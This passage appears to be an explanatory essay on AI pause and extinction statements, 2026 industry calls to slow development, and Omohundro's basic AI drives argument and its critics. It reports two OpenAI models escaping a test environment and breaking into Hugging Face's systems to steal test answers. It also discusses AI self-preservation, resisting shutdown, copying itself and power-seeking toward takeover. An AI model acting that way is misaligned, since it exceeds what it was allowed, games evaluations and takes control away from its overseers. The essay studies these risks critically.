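The question about resuming matters most, because a pause without a test for ending it either ends arbitrarily or goes on forever. Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's followers at least had a consistent answer, though he did not share their position. They would resume only when people understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it would do nothing bad.

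Provable safety is a less demanding test, because developers could resume once they had a proof that the AI could not get past certain limits. For training, the limits would have to apply to the data centre, because nobody can prove much about a network that does not exist yet. A regulator might, for example, allow a training run only on chips with a verified cut-off.

That would be a clear test, and an engineer could say whether a data centre passed it. But passing would show only that people could stop the machine, not that they would notice a reason to stop it in time or that the finished model would be safe to release. Answering those questions requires the missing definition of harm. So provable safety gives Omohundro a coherent answer for some kinds of danger, which is more than Aaronson found in many of the signers, but it does not establish when AI in general is safe enough.

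### From a time limit to conditions

The labs did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, at a time when people were afraid of looking like Luddites. He counted the hearings in the US Senate and the wide public debate as successes.

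Tegmark gave this account after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to describe the aim as more modest. But it fits FLI's statement, made the week the letter appeared, that the proposal could help "channel the political will" for regulation. He now wanted an agency for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to wait until they had shown that a system was safe, and any pause would result from the safety standards.

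In October 2025, FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets conditions instead of a time limit. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the early signers included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, along with political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. FLI's website later showed 134,015 signatures. The newsletter does not mention Omohundro, and his position on the statement is unconfirmed.

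The statement answers Aaronson's question about resuming, but its two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, both depend on opinion. Scientists could reach a consensus without a proof, or reject a proof because they doubted its assumptions, and no proof could supply public support. Omohundro might also worry that a powerful AI could manipulate these opinions. However, a convincing demonstration of provable limits is one of the few things that might produce a scientific consensus on control.

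### Calls for a slowdown in late 2026

The heads of some leading AI companies now support a slowdown too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. The statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The models' behaviour fits Omohundro's account of the basic drives.

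His hardware proposals are the kind of tool these employees want. A company cannot safely slow down unless it knows that its rivals have too, and chips that enforce a limit could provide that assurance.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed "pacing" but stressed that progress would remain rapid, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic itself was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before.

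*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block their release and further training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future models, and it has moved the training of its next model from November to January. These measures slow development without stopping it, and none requires a mathematical proof.

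*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, so its ban would begin well below the level in FLI's 2025 statement. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill in September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

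The Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Safety experts have already objected that Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported on 1 December. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI rules Congress passed.

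## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

A person can accept some of the statement's claims but not others. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". That comparison is loose, since two dangers can both deserve priority without being equally likely or deadly. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes a stronger comparison, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

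The sentence contains no probability, date, cause or remedy, so it could be signed both by someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% this century and by someone who expects extinction within ten years. The missing cause matters most for Omohundro, whose argument about basic drives mainly concerns loss of control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), CAIS divided the risks of AI into eight categories, including AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and machines that people can no longer control. A signer could have had any of these in mind.

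Omohundro is on the fuller list of signers on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website, but not on the short list on its current page for the statement. CAIS says it confirmed signers by email or personal contact.

### Why the statement is so short

CAIS explains in the preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks when the public is discussing so many others. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her. A public list shows her that many of them agree, and lets them know that she knows.

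Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave a more practical reason for keeping the statement short. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that a longer text can bury its main message and that people "might object to small details". He hoped the statement would lead others to think about policies.

Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement did not mention a pause, so he could sign it, as could Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, whose institute had asked the labs to stop training larger models, also signed. So did Scott Aaronson, despite his doubts about how anyone would know when to end a pause. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signers at publication.

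Even so, the sentence was too strong for some. No leader from Meta signed it, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted the absence of Yann LeCun. He had signed the 2015 research letter, but supporting safety research is a much smaller commitment than agreeing that extinction is a serious risk.

### Present harms and company interests

Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted the lab heads. The statement made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that would limit it. The columnist Brian Merchant had already argued that apocalyptic warnings served Altman's marketing. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated about a link between that funding and AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times added that social media companies had once asked for regulation too, and had gained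 a say when governments wrote the laws.

These are good reasons to give the lab heads' signatures little weight as evidence of danger. They apply much less to the many professors of physics, law and philosophy who signed, who had no AI products to sell. Omohundro ran an AI company, but he had been making the same argument since 2007, eight years before OpenAI was founded.

Other critics objected to making extinction risk a priority. The linguist Emily Bender wanted people to worry about the harm that companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was more worried about propaganda, bias and the kind of slow damage to society that he attributed to social media.

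In its press release, the Center for AI Safety agreed that addressing the harms people already suffer was crucial, but argued that preparing for more advanced systems was also necessary. Hendrycks pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. His reply shows that the two concerns are compatible, but it doesn't rule out competition between them for attention and money. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had reason to fear such competition but signed anyway. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

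### From a chess machine to extinction

None of this settles whether AI could in fact cause extinction. Omohundro's basic AI drives suggest one way it might happen:

1. Capable AI systems pursue goals.
2. Most goals make survival and resources useful.
3. Pursuing survival and resources far enough conflicts with what people need.
4. People may be unable to stop it.

Omohundro argues mainly for the first two steps in his 2008 paper. The others need separate support, because a machine may seek more resources without taking everything, and may resist people without defeating them.

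Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains a longer version of the argument, with six premises. Someone can be worried without being sure of any of them. If they give each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, which would be more than enough to justify making the risk a global priority.

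Omohundro's reason for expecting AI to pursue goals comes from economics. In an abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* posted before publication, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a score. An agent that does not act to maximise its expected score can be exploited. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If that person pays $10 for each move to a preferred city, they spend $30 on three moves and end up back where they started. A machine that could rewrite its own code would have a reason to remove such flaws.

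Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine that plays chess or directs air traffic needs desires. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes the related objection that a program's goal means nothing outside the space it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which search only moves on the board, none of which can stop someone from pulling the plug.

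But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to reach a goal, and an AI agent with access to computers fits that definition much better. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to get test answers went well outside the task as its designers intended it. The incident is evidence that current models can pursue a goal by unplanned means, but not that they have stable long-term goals or try to avoid shutdown.

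Omohundro called tendencies such as self-preservation and gathering resources "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Gallow used decision theory to test a version of this claim. He supposed that an AI's desires were chosen at random and asked whether it would be more likely than chance to pick certain kinds of action. He found a bias towards actions that leave less to luck, preserve the AI's current desires and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the delivery.

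These biases can also conflict. More plans involve gaining power because it opens up more choices, but those plans leave more to chance. Gallow says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require it. In his talk, Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and reveals it to deter attackers.

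In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result closer to Omohundro's view. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains that they defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and showed that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, nearly all of which shutdown would remove.

As a simplified example, suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four states from best to worst. The shutdown state ranks first in 6 of them and one of the other states ranks first in 18, so a machine with a randomly chosen ranking would stay on 75% of the time.

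Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the machine can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, there are twelve in all, and one of the nine comes first in 75% of rankings. By the same reasoning, most machines would now enter Dreamland. A sophisticated machine might treat the nine states as one because they are so similar, but in that case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

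This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, especially since developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. It is weaker against Omohundro's chess example, which begins with a known goal and needs no counting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also answer the milk example. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, they are concerned with open-ended goals that no amount of resources can fully satisfy. A machine with even one such goal would always have a use for more matter and energy.

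Thorstad's most important objection is that finding power useful is very different from pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. It would cause extinction only if it cared so little about people that no other goal restrained it.

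He also doubts that future systems will follow instructions as blindly as some examples assume. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, answering that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act on a long task with real resources. The models that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why theft is wrong. But many known cases of AI learning the wrong goal involve simple systems and small harms. Thorstad mentions an agent that earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. As he says, no such case comes close to the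 indifference that a catastrophe would require.

In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI with a chess program that defeats its opponent without feeling competitive. They also argue that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building rivals to it, which would create a conflict even if it had plenty of resources. That motive is plausible, but the least well-supported step in the argument is the assumption that the AI's concern for people would be too weak to restrain it.

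Omohundro gave reasons to think that a sufficiently intelligent machine might be hard to switch off. In his 2008 talk, he predicted that it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, for instance by building other agents to do what it could not. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that a system would have reason to spread copies of itself widely, so that losing one would matter less.

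Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown would not show that a machine wanted to disempower humanity. It would only make a machine that did want this harder to stop. A threat also would not last if it had an easy technical fix. Whether a fix exists depends on the machine's capabilities and the quality of people's defences, which an argument about goals cannot settle. Losing control would not necessarily mean extinction either. People might survive with little say over their future, unless the machine killed them or took what they needed to live.

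In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reasonably concludes that the idea behind the drives, that power is useful for many goals, has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. The argument is therefore a good reason to take the possibility of extinction seriously, but not to expect extinction.

### A shared diagnosis without a remedy

Omohundro clearly took the risk of extinction seriously. Three weeks before CAIS published the statement, he introduced his MIT talk with the claim that half of AI researchers saw a more than 10% chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AGI, though his written summary gives no source for this figure. The statement therefore fits his diagnosis better than the other three texts.

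The 2023 statement does not mention Omohundro's remedy, which addresses the last step of the argument. In 2008 he thought it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves, but by 2023 he was proposing provable barriers.

Signers did not have to agree with any of this, and could accept the statement while rejecting provable safety. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin signed, though his paper *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues against the dangerous form of the claim that most goals lead to the same means. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, also signed. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of method that Omohundro considered too "soft".
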